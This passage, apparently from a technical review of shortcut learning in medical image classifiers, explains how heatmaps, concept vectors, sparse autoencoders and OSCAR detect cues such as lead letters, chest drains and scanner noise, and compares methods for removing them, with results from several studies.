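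If a model's score is three times the value of one pixel plus the value of a second, the gradients are 3 and 1, so the first pixel looks three times as important. If the pixel values are 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying each by its gradient gives contributions of 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel looks three times as important. Both results are correct, because gradients describe the effect of a small change in a pixel, while contributions divide the current score among the pixels. A pixel with a value of zero always has a contribution of zero under this method. If the software stores black as zero, the dark air around a collapsed lung could therefore show no contribution even when the model used its darkness.

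Pahde and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation in their bone age study. This method starts with the model's score and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron divides its credit among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In its basic form, the credit of neuron j is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ ÷ Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation (the strength of its response), wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is that neuron's credit. If a neuron with a credit of 4 received three quarters of its input from a feature that responds to the lead letter, that feature gets a credit of 3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the finished heatmap divides the score among the pixels.

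Other methods stop at a late layer, where each value describes a large area of the image. The common method Grad-CAM weights the late features by their gradients. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) instead uses attention weights, which control how much a model uses each part of its input. Its 8 by 8 grid is stretched over an image of 256 by 256 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, enough for a lead letter and some of the bone beside it.

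Even a sharp heatmap shows only which parts of an image a prediction is attributed to. If it highlights a letter on a hand X-ray, it doesn't reveal whether the network used the letter's size, style or mere presence. In the glaucoma experiment, a network apparently learned to use the size of the cut-out optic disc, and a heatmap centred on the disc would have looked medically correct without revealing this.

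### Looking for patterns across many images

Each heatmap explains one prediction, and few people could study thousands of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) calculates how much each pixel, or each unit in an internal layer, contributed to the prediction for every image. It then groups images with similar patterns, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. If a network usually judges a mole by its colour and shape but sometimes by a plaster beside it, the images with plasters may form their own group. Pahde and colleagues found an isolated group of plaster images when they applied SpRAy to a skin cancer network.

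Concept relevance propagation examines one internal feature at a time. It passes credit back through the network as before, but keeps only the credit that flows through that feature. Researchers then collect the images in which the feature received the most credit and darken the parts that did not contribute to it. The parts left visible might show a row of plasters, a set of rulers or, in the bone age networks, the letter "L".

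Choosing the images by credit is better for this purpose than choosing those that activate the feature most strongly, because a feature may respond strongly to a hospital's tag without affecting the diagnosis. Such a feature would receive little credit.

Only concept relevance propagation revealed the "L". SpRAy produced no matching group, and Pahde and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that SpRAy detects images whose whole explanation is unusual. Unlike a plaster in the skin data, which is either present or absent and points to one answer, the letter changes gradually in size with age and can influence all five age classes, always alongside evidence from the bones. Images containing the letter might therefore never separate from the rest, although a single internal feature could still respond clearly to it.

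*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties with inspecting individual neurons: several may represent the same thing, and one may respond to several unrelated things. A cue spread across many neurons might not stand out in any of them, even if images containing it have similar heatmaps. Someone also has to recognise the cue as non-medical, which is easy for a plaster but difficult for a slight change in texture.

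### Fitting a direction to an artefact

Once researchers have found some images with an artefact, they can look for others with a concept activation vector. This is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that represents the artefact. One way to calculate it is to subtract two averages:

h = average activations with the artefact − average activations without it.

The score of a new image x is then

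s(x) = h · a(x) = Σⱼ hⱼaⱼ(x),

where a(x) is the list of activations that the image produces. A high score suggests that the artefact is present.

The original method instead trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of images and uses its weights as h, which can give a misleading direction. Suppose one neuron responds to the letter plus the image's brightness, and another responds to brightness alone. The classifier can detect the letter perfectly by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding a letter changes only the first neuron, so the letter's true direction is (1, 0). Subtracting the two sets' average activations gives this direction if both sets are equally bright on average. The classifier's weights are good for finding images with the letter, but moving the activations along them doesn't reproduce the effect of adding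 a letter, because it also changes the second neuron.

In the 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues used these vectors to reduce the work of labelling artefacts. They start with a few known examples, rank the other images by score and have people check the highest-scoring ones. They use the corrected labels to compute a better vector, and can then repeat the process. To find where an artefact lies in an image, they give each neuron a starting credit of hⱼaⱼ(x) and pass it back to the pixels. They then apply a threshold to the resulting heatmap to get an outline. The method outlined rulers and plasters on skin images and pacemakers on chest X-rays.

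The researchers applied the whole procedure to four tasks: detecting melanoma, abnormalities of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and heart disease in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The same calculation works for an ECG trace because the vectors depend on activations rather than pixels. They found both real and planted artefacts in two older kinds of image network and in vision transformers, a newer kind that processes an image as a set of patches.

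A good artefact vector shows that a network encodes the artefact, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe several ways to measure dependence, the simplest being

dependence = ∇s(z) · v.

Here z is the list of activations, s(z) is the model's score for the diagnosis, and v is the artefact's direction. The product gives the change in the score for a small step along v. If it is zero, the network may detect a chest drain without the drain affecting the score, at least for small changes. The result is only as reliable as v, because if v mixes the drain with signs of disease, a proper diagnosis would look like a shortcut.

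### Sorting thousands of features automatically

Both kinds of feature inspection are slow when a network has thousands of features, and neurons that respond to several things are hard to label. Sparse autoencoders address the labelling problem. They are additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing.

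Fel and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for shortcuts in the diagnosis of pneumothorax. They trained it on the output of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray network that represents each image as 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax, then asked a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each feature and score it from 0 to 10. A high score meant that the feature marked a tube, drain or similar line under one prompt, and any cue that was not evidence of pneumothorax under the other.

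The language model scored 24 features at 8 or higher with the narrower prompt and 38 features with the broader one. Besides drains, the broader search found ECG leads, black padding at the edge of the image, and a border with printed text and side markers. Nobody had told the language model which images contained drains or asked it specifically about markers. The search therefore has an advantage over a data audit, which can rank only recorded attributes.

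To check the result, the researchers built a set of eight directions from the selected features and compared it with a drain direction calculated from labelled images. The match was about 0.98, where 1 means that the eight directions fully contain the labelled one. Eight random directions among 768 would be expected to reach about 0.1, so the match is unlikely to be accidental. However, the eight directions were not fully independent of drain labels, because the researchers had used labels to choose the 600 X-rays behind them, with equal numbers with and without drains in each diagnostic group. In an ordinary collection, drains might not stand out so clearly.

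The shortcut was artificially strong because, in the 1,152 training images, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. The test images were split into four groups, one for each combination of drain and disease. A simple classifier trained on the 1,152 images was right for 33.3% of its worst group, while one trained on balanced images reached 56.0%. Neither figure is precise, because each group had only 25 test images.

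Someone with medical expertise also needs to check the language model's judgments. For example, the edge of a collapsed lung can appear as a thin line, so a feature that responds to lines might represent the disease as well as drains. A feature with a high score is a candidate for testing, but the audit alone doesn't establish that the finished classifier uses that feature.

### Comparing what three models look at

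A person can recognise a drain in a heatmap, but not a cue that only a network can detect. OSCAR, a method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue. If a disease network uses a patient's sex as a shortcut, its heatmap should highlight some of the same regions as the heatmap of a network trained to predict sex.

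OSCAR compares three networks. The first is the disease network under examination, and the second predicts sex. The third also predicts the disease, but its training data have about the same disease rate in men and women, so sex is little help in making the prediction. OSCAR makes heatmaps for all three and divides each image into regions, using a grid, groups of similar pixels or an anatomical atlas. It ranks the regions in each image by their average heatmap value, then takes each region's median rank across all the test images to get a single ranking for each network.

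The disease and sex networks may credit the same region for unrelated reasons. Partial correlation, one of OSCAR's measures, allows for this by using the balanced network as a reference. The standard formula is

r(D, S | B) = (r_DS − r_DB × r_SB) ÷ √((1 − r_DB²)(1 − r_SB²)),

where D is the disease network, S the sex network and B the balanced one. Suppose the rankings of D and S have a correlation of 0.80, those of D and B 0.70, and those of S and B 0.60. The partial correlation is about 0.67, which suggests that D resembles the sex network more than a normal disease network would. If the correlation between D and S were only 0.42, the result would be zero, because their shared resemblance to B would account for all of it.

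Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs and on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, checking in both cases whether the networks used sex as a shortcut. They report that OSCAR's measures stayed stable when they retrained the networks or divided the images differently, and changed with the strength of the link between sex and disease in the training data. A map of the regions that contributed most shows where the suspected cue is, but it may not show what the cue is.

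The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Two networks could use different information from the same region, and the balanced network might also use shortcuts. OSCAR also requires records of the suspected attribute and enough data to train two extra networks, which a hospital testing a finished product may not have.

### Does the credit fall on the disease?

All of these methods except the autoencoder audit rely at some point on an explanation method to assign credit, so researchers have checked whether the credit goes to sensible places. A 2022 study compared seven heatmap methods across three network designs and ten chest findings. For each combination, the researchers trained an ensemble of 30 networks, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the heatmaps consistently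 located the findings less well than radiologists did.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) obtained a similar result with Grad-CAM. It measured how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the area experts had outlined.

| Images | Findings | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% | |
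| CheXpert | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% | |
| VinDr-CXR | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% | |
| CheXpert findings with a radiologist comparison | 520 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |

Individual results differ widely from the average. Heatmaps from DenseNet-121, an older type of image network, located 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in VinDr-CXR. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place. *XBench* (2025), a comparison of models trained on images and text, also found that heatmaps were less accurate for small or diffuse abnormalities.

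Models that answer questions about images can do worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 637 PadChest images. The true area of a finding received 3.7% of the model's attention, compared with 4.2% for a similar box shifted elsewhere and 4.8–5.2% for random boxes. On other X-rays, where radiologists had outlined the findings exactly, no method of explaining such models put more than 22% of its credit inside the outline. The images themselves were not the problem, since ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays did significantly better than chance on the same test.

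*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its own radiology model, argues that this kind of measurement is too strict because a model can attend to the right part of the body without tracing the edge of an abnormality. That is a reasonable objection to scores that require an exact outline, but it doesn't explain why a model would attend less to the true area than to a random box.

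In *Cross-modal triage network*, a radiologist graded 116 heatmaps from 5 (centred on the disease) to 1 (focused on unrelated anatomy or hardware). A misplaced heatmap can still be useful, since one that highlights hardware gives researchers something specific to test. But when a heatmap misses the disease, the model may have used something else, or it may have used the disease and the heatmap failed to show it.

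### Does the credit show what the model used?

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing part of the image and checking whether the answer changes. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) built a test from X-rays in which editing the marked medical areas changed a model's answer but editing the background did not, which showed that the answer depended on the marked areas. The researchers then measured how well heatmaps matched those areas by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A method based on a model's attention scored only about 16% to 20%, depending on the part of the body.

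This is difficult partly because an answer may depend on several places at once. In 44.7% of the cases in one part of the test, the evidence covered more than two anatomical regions, so a heatmap with one bright spot could not represent all of it.

*Reveal to Revise* gives an even clearer example of the difference between the credit a feature receives in a heatmap and how much the model uses it. Pahde and colleagues planted words on skin images and then corrected an EfficientNet-B0 network with one method. Its accuracy on images with the words rose from 30.2% to 79.4%. The words' share of the credit also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so someone looking only at the heatmaps would have missed the improvement.

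A model may also answer correctly without the area that a doctor would examine. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that hiding the area marked by radiologists changed only a minority of correct answers. In such cases, a heatmap centred on the disease would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Comparing heatmaps with an average anatomy

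A heatmap that overlaps well with the disease can still be misleading, because many diseases tend to appear in the same places. Suppose 70 of 100 abnormalities lie at the base of the right lung. A program that always marks that spot would be right 70 times without using any image data.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four image-and-text models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. They compared the models' attention with areas marked by radiologists in three public collections and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. They also compared it with templates showing the average location of each abnormality. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, a Russian news report, attention was no more accurate than the templates on typical cases, but MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did respond to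 the individual image when an abnormality was in an unusual place.

Unusual cases are more informative than typical ones because the true location differs from where a template of average anatomy would place it. On a typical case, a model that examines the image closely can produce the same heatmap as one that has only learned average anatomy. The result therefore does not show that all four models ignored typical images.

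The audit also found that the models located abnormalities less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, even a convincing heatmap would partly reflect the diagnosis rather than show how the model reached it.

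Two radiologists also rated heatmaps in a study of 124 cases. They preferred MedGemma's heatmaps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked areas. The researchers think a broader heatmap may be more useful to a doctor, who needs to see the tissue around an abnormality. Neither the radiologists' ratings nor the overlap score measures how faithfully a heatmap shows what the model relied on.

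### Cues with no location

Heatmaps are little help when the cue is spread across the whole image. A scanner's noise covers the lungs as well as the background, so the heatmap for a network that relies on noise may highlight the lungs. If the attribution were spread evenly and the lungs filled 40% of the image, they would receive 40% of it. Contrast is even harder to locate because it is a difference between pixels. Changing it has a large effect at the edges of the heart and ribs, so a network that uses contrast might produce a heatmap that highlights anatomy.

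Methods that cover one part of an image at a time can also miss a cue that repeats across the image. For example, a network could identify the hospital system from most small squares of an NIH chest X-ray, each viewed on its own. If a diagnosis relied on that signature, covering one square would leave it visible in many others, and the prediction might not change. The method could therefore assign almost no importance to each square, even though the squares together determined the prediction.

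Artefact relevance fails here as well because it needs an object to measure, whereas a concept activation vector can be calculated without one. Pahde and colleagues reduced each feature's responses to its single strongest value anywhere in the image before calculating the vector, which discards location. Researchers could use images from two scanners to calculate a direction for the difference in noise, then score new images by it. They would first have to balance the diagnoses between the scanners, or the direction would also reflect differences in disease. To find out whether the network uses the noise, they would then have to change it across the whole image and check whether the diagnosis changes.

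## Can a shortcut be removed?

Developers who know which cue a model relies on can often reduce the cue's influence by changing the training images, changing how the network learns, or adjusting the network after training. Most of these methods require someone to identify the cue first, and nobody has shown that a corrected model is free of shortcuts.

### Changing the training images

The most direct correction is to remove the cue from the images. Developers can crop an X-ray to the bones or cover everything around the hand, as the makers of Deeplasia did. This does little harm if nothing outside the hand is relevant to the answer, but it does not help with scanner noise or a chest drain that crosses the lung. An image generator can erase a label, but it may also alter the bones.

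Balancing leaves the cue in the images but breaks its link with the diagnosis. Suppose that 95 of 100 training images follow a link between a marker and a disease, and 5 contradict it. Sampling each of the 5 exceptions 19 times as often as each of the other images stops the marker from predicting the disease. Reweighting has the same aim, but it counts an error on an exception 19 times as much in the loss function. Neither method adds information, since the training set still contains only 5 exceptions.

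Müller and Berens tested balancing on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They chose the training images so that, in 95% of them, the patient's sex predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs, then tested the networks on images with the link reversed. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.46, and one trained on balanced images had 0.84.

Two reweighting methods did much worse in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. GroupDRO gives the most weight to the combination of diagnosis and cue where the network does worst. Just Train Twice needs no record of the cue, because it trains one network and then gives more weight to the images that network got wrong. The researchers added noise or small squares to X-rays used to detect collapsed lungs, with a 95% link to the diagnosis. They took the share of cases a network found in images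 that followed the link and subtracted the share it found in images that contradicted it. A gap of 1 means that the network found every case in the first group and none in the second.

| Training method | Gap with noise | Gap with squares in random places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| GroupDRO | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The number of training images that contradicted the link may partly explain why the two studies differ. Müller and Berens selected their images from 100,014, whereas the training set here had 2,914, of which only about 70 in each class would have contradicted the link. The researchers here also used the recommended settings for each method without adjusting them to these images.

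Cropping, covering and balancing all require someone to identify the cue, and balancing also requires a record of which images have it. The record has to describe the property the network uses, so balancing hand X-rays by whether they contain a lead letter would not help if the network uses the letter's size. Every extra cue also divides the data further. Ten yes-or-no cues and a yes-or-no diagnosis give 2,048 combinations, many of which would have no patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, add that developers may not know in advance how common a disease is at each hospital, and may have only the finished model, not its training data.

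Some changes to the training images can counter a shortcut that nobody has identified, but they work only against certain kinds. CutMix replaces part of each training image with a patch from another. It almost eliminated the effect of the randomly placed squares, even when they predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training. On a test where the squares were equally common in both classes, the AUROC was 0.76, about the same as for a network trained on clean images. When the shortcut was noise, the AUROC was only 0.53. A patch can cover a square, but it leaves the noise in the rest of the image. CutMix can also cover a small sign of disease.

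### Penalising attention to a marked artefact

A method called "right for the right reasons" adds a penalty to the loss when a network responds to pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant:

total loss = L + λ × Σᵢ (Mᵢ × ∂L/∂xᵢ)².

L is the ordinary loss and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The mask Mᵢ is 1 on the artefact and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty rises if making the lead letter slightly brighter would change the loss. Sensitivity to the bones adds nothing to the penalty. The method needs an outline of the artefact in every image that contains it, although software can draw most of these outlines from a few examples.

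Pahde and colleagues applied a version of this penalty to their bone age networks, retraining only the final layers. In VGG-16, the letter's share of the heatmap credit fell from 29.6% to 9.6%. Accuracy on the poisoned images, which had letters pasted in from other X-rays, rose only from 62.2% to 65.7%, about 44 more correct answers out of roughly 1,261. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed, so the gap between the two shrank from 16.4 to 12.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the pasted letters hide bone, which no correction could repair.

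The form of the penalty may also help to explain the small gain. Pahde and colleagues found the original version unstable and used

penalty = Σᵢ |gᵢ|Mᵢ ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖M‖),

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose that the letter covers one pixel with a gradient of 3 and that one other pixel has a gradient of 4. The penalty is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If the other gradient rises to 10, the penalty falls to 0.29, although the network responds to the letter as strongly as before. Artefact relevance is also a share, so it could improve in the same way. The published results do not show whether this happened.

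The penalty was more effective against the artificial shortcut. On hand images with planted words, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 58.5%. On skin images with planted words, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 35.6% to 75.7%, but VGG-16's rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the words were too strong a signal in VGG-16 for new final layers to find another way to classify the images.

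Developers can instead teach a network where the disease is, without having to identify a particular cue. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained vision transformers either to outline lesions or to match images with medical text. They report that both tasks drew the networks' attention towards lesions, and that matching images with text worked better. Experts need time to draw outlines. The text was a phrase made from the diagnosis label, with no information about the lesion's location.

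### Separating the disease from the cue

Another approach lets the network learn the cue but tries to keep it out of the features used for diagnosis. Müller and Berens trained networks to reduce each image to four numbers. The first pair, z₁, predicts the disease and the second pair, z₂, predicts the cue. The training minimises

total loss = average of the two prediction losses + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the pairs depend on each other. If the disease pair also reveals the patient's sex, it will depend on the sex pair, and D will rise.

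The benchmark compared several choices of D. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in one pair of numbers are also far apart in the other. Another method uses an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the pairs, and maximum mean discrepancy compares their distributions. The benchmark also tested adversarial training, in which a classifier tries to predict the cue from the network's features while the network learns to make it fail.

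The researchers also used retinal scans labelled for drusen, small deposits beneath the retina. They filtered some scans to imitate the noise of a particular machine. The table gives the AUROC when the link between cue and disease was reversed, and how accurately a simple classifier could predict the cue from the disease features (50% is chance).

| Method | X-rays, AUROC | Sex readable | Retina, AUROC | Noise readable | Training time, X-rays |
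|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% | 6 min |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% | 52 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% | 5 min |

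Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with balancing. The combination trained quickly and nearly removed the cue from the disease features. But on the chest X-rays it predicted the disease no better than balancing alone, as the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. After balancing alone, sex could still be partly predicted from the features, but the diagnosis no longer depended on it much. The retinal scans provide better evidence for the combination.

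Maximum mean discrepancy may have done badly because it compares the distributions of the two pairs of features rather than measuring their dependence on each other. It is zero whenever the distributions match, even if the pairs are identical and so depend on each other completely. When the researchers combined it with balancing on the retinal scans, the disease features predicted the noise with 96% accuracy and the noise features predicted drusen with 80%, so both pairs apparently held much the same information. Müller and Berens suggest a different cause, that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

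These methods require the cue to be recorded for the training images, and they brought only limited gains when the link was moderate. They can also discard useful evidence. If a sign of disease looks different in men and women, a network that removes all information about sex may lose some of the information needed to detect it.

### Learning from cleaner examples

Jabbour and colleagues tested an early method for avoiding a shortcut without balancing the target disease. They wanted to detect heart failure in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. In their skewed training set, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. In the test set, age and heart failure were not linked.

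Researchers first trained a network on large public X-ray collections, then trained it to detect pneumonia in a hospital's patients, where the diagnosis was not correlated with age. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on heart failure data in which diagnosis and age were correlated. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for standard training. The idea is that the network learns to recognise signs such as fluid in the lungs from the pneumonia data, and the last layer is too simple to learn much about age from the heart failure data. Retraining more of the network made the results worse.

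The test set had only 111 patients, so both figures are imprecise. Part of the gain probably came from the additional X-rays, since the standard network was first trained on everyday photographs. The method also needs data on a related disease that do not contain the same shortcut. This may explain why retraining the last layers worked here but did little for VGG-16 and the planted words on skin images, where the earlier layers had already learned from images with the shortcut.

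The 2025 distillation study replaces the related disease with a small, clean set of images of the same disease. A "specialist teacher" network trains on this set, and a student network trains on the larger set that contains the cue. The researchers attach probes at several depths of both networks and train the student with

total loss = ordinary loss + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities at depth i, and KL measures how far apart they are. The student therefore pays a price if it becomes confident at a depth where the teacher is still unsure. This is useful because different cues make a network overconfident at different depths.

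The teacher used 20% of the training images. In the student's images, the cue predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The table gives the AUROC for collapsed lungs on test images where the cue was equally common in both classes.

| Network | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Teacher guides final output only | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
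| Teacher guides intermediate layers too | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Trained on clean images | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The student nearly matched a network trained without the cue. With noise, however, it still found far fewer collapsed lungs when the cue was misleading, with a gap of 0.38 compared with 0.13 for the network trained on clean images. The teacher's own score also matters to a developer, because the larger set is worth using only if the student does better than the teacher.

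Nobody has to label the cue in the student's large training set, but someone has to keep it out of the teacher's small one. As few as 56 clean skin images reduced the bias substantially. Images from another hospital also worked, although about 400 of them helped less than about 140 from the student's own source. The student became noticeably worse when noise or a fixed square appeared on 5% of the diseased images in the teacher's set, whereas randomly placed squares did little harm even at 15%. This sensitivity is a problem for scanner signatures, which networks learn easily but the person choosing the images will struggle to see. All the cues in these experiments were artificial.

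### Adjusting a trained model

Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks by shifting their internal activations. If h is the direction that represents an artefact in some layer, the corrected activations are

a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x)h.

When h has a length of 1, γ(x) is the target score minus the image's own score along h. For example, if images without a lead letter score 2 on average and a new image scores 7, setting γ to −5 makes the image look typical of those without a letter, at least along h.

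This version works while the model is in use and needs no retraining. It raised accuracy on the hands with pasted letters by only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the network. In one case, VGG-16 with the planted words, it reduced accuracy on the original images from 80.3% to 58.8%, possibly because the direction contained information about the hands as well as the words.

The other version shifts every image towards the artefact during brief retraining. All images then look as if they contain a letter, so a letter no longer helps the final layers tell them apart. With the planted words, this version raised VGG-16's poisoned accuracy from 13.6% to 64.7% and slightly raised its original accuracy, to 81.8%.

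Kina and Petersen correct the model's probabilities without changing its internal features. Their argument starts from calibration, which means, for example, that about 75% of the patients given a 75% probability of disease have it. In their training images, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, as did 25% of patients without one. If equal numbers of patients have and don't have a pneumothorax, then 75% of those with a drain have the disease, compared with 25% of those without a drain.

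A model that is well calibrated in both groups must give average probabilities of 75% and 25%. It therefore has to learn a different prior (the probability before considering the lungs) for each group. When the lungs give no evidence either way, the model assigns a 75% probability of disease to a patient with a drain and 25% to one without. Ordinary training rewards this shortcut because these probabilities are correct for the training images, but they are wrong wherever the relationship between drains and disease is different.

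The remedy is to recalibrate each group as if the disease were equally common in both. To move a probability r from the group's prevalence π to a common prevalence π*, the formula is

new probability = (π*/π)r ÷ [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)].

With a common prevalence of 50%, the probability for a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while the probability for a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax falls from 0.60 to 0.33. The patient with the pneumothorax now ranks above the one without. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group's validation images, weighted so that both diagnoses counted equally.

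This raised the AUROC of an ordinary DenseNet-121 from 0.23 to 0.73 on test images with the link reversed. They conclude that the network had kept real signs of disease and that the problem was mainly in its final step. With the link in its original direction, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, although their discussion says it rose in both tests. The drop is expected, since the near-perfect score had depended on the drains.

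With features from MedImageInsight, recalibration raised the reversed score from 0.64 to 0.89 and lowered the other from 0.90 to 0.73. Recalibration may have corrected too much, or the untreated cases may have been easier to see, but the test sets were too small to distinguish between these explanations.

Another limit of recalibration is that a steadily rising correction curve leaves the order of patients within each group unchanged. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the model would rank patients exactly as before. More realistic probabilities could still make its alarm threshold work better. Neither test can reveal this limit, because both compare ill patients from one group with healthy patients from the other, which is the only comparison the method changes.

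Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and an error would lead to the wrong correction. Kina and Petersen therefore propose a second method that needs this information only during training. It penalises a network if, among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a drain get a different average score from those without. With MedImageInsight, it did about as well as recalibration, scoring 0.89 with the link reversed and 0.77 with the original link.

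### Has the model stopped using the cue?

The corrected bone age networks show that a heatmap can't establish whether a shortcut can be removed. In the table, "penalty" means penalizing attention to the letter, and "shift" means shifting activations during retraining.

| Network and correction | Artefact relevance | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 29.6% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
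| VGG-16, penalty | 9.6% | 78.5% | 65.7% |
| VGG-16, shift | 29.9% | 78.1% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-18, none | 23.3% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-18, penalty | 16.4% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18, shift | 21.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 35.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, penalty | 24.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, shift | 35.3% | 77.7% | 72.9% |

The best correction was the shift in ResNet-18, which brought poisoned accuracy to within 1.7 percentage points of the original, but the letter still received almost as much credit as before. Someone judging by the heatmaps would have chosen the penalty in VGG-16, which removed two thirds of the credit but closed only about a fifth of the accuracy gap. Another method in the study, which penalises the estimated contribution of the marked pixels instead of their gradients, lowered the letter's share in ResNet-18 from 23.3%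 to 19.6% but left poisoned accuracy at 66.6%.

Pahde and colleagues think the shift leaves the credit high because it doesn't penalize attention to the artefact and only encourages the network to classify the image in other ways. No method was best for all three networks, and the shift made EfficientNet-B0 slightly worse on the poisoned images.

A network trained to ignore one cue may switch to another, as the knee X-ray researchers reported. Pahde and colleagues looked for the same problem in a VGG-16 network for skin images. They corrected the network for ink, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping the earlier penalties at each step so that it would not relearn the old cues.

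| Cues corrected | Relevance of ink | Relevance of plasters | Relevance of rulers | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 80.1% |
| Ink | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 80.0% |
| Ink and plasters | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 79.7% |
| Ink, plasters and rulers | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 79.9% |

Correcting for ink also reduced the credit given to plasters, perhaps because some internal features respond to both. The last step slightly raised the share for ink, but none of the three cues replaced the others. The model's behaviour again changed less than its heatmaps. From the first row to the last, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.4% on images with ink pasted in, from 71.5% to 74.5% with plasters and from 68.7% to 71.8% with rulers.

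Pahde and colleagues found no new shortcut after these corrections, but they had retrained only the final layers, so the network could not learn new features. They warn that new biases might appear if developers retrain more of the network, which may be necessary to remove a strong shortcut.

The specialist teacher offers some hope because it does not target one cue at a time. When the researchers planted two cues at once, one for each diagnosis, the student usually performed close to a network trained on clean images. However, the teacher's images contained neither cue, and a developer could not guarantee that for cues nobody has noticed. Müller and Berens acknowledge that networks may switch from one cue to another, but they corrected for only one cue in each dataset and did not test whether this happened.

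A test of whether a network switches from one shortcut to another would need two cues that both predict the diagnosis, such as a marker and scanner noise. Researchers would measure how much the network's AUROC falls when they reverse the link between noise and disease, both before and after correcting the network for the marker. If the fall grew from 0.05 to 0.15, for example, the correction would have made the network more dependent on the noise.

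## What should be shown before a diagnostic model is used on patients?

Developers who have corrected a shortcut, or who believe their model never had one, still have to show that the model works on the patients it is meant for. A good average score is not enough to show this. Doctors also need to know how well the model performs when a likely shortcut cue is missing or misleading, and whether it keeps performing well once hospitals start using it.

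### Evidence from chest X-ray software

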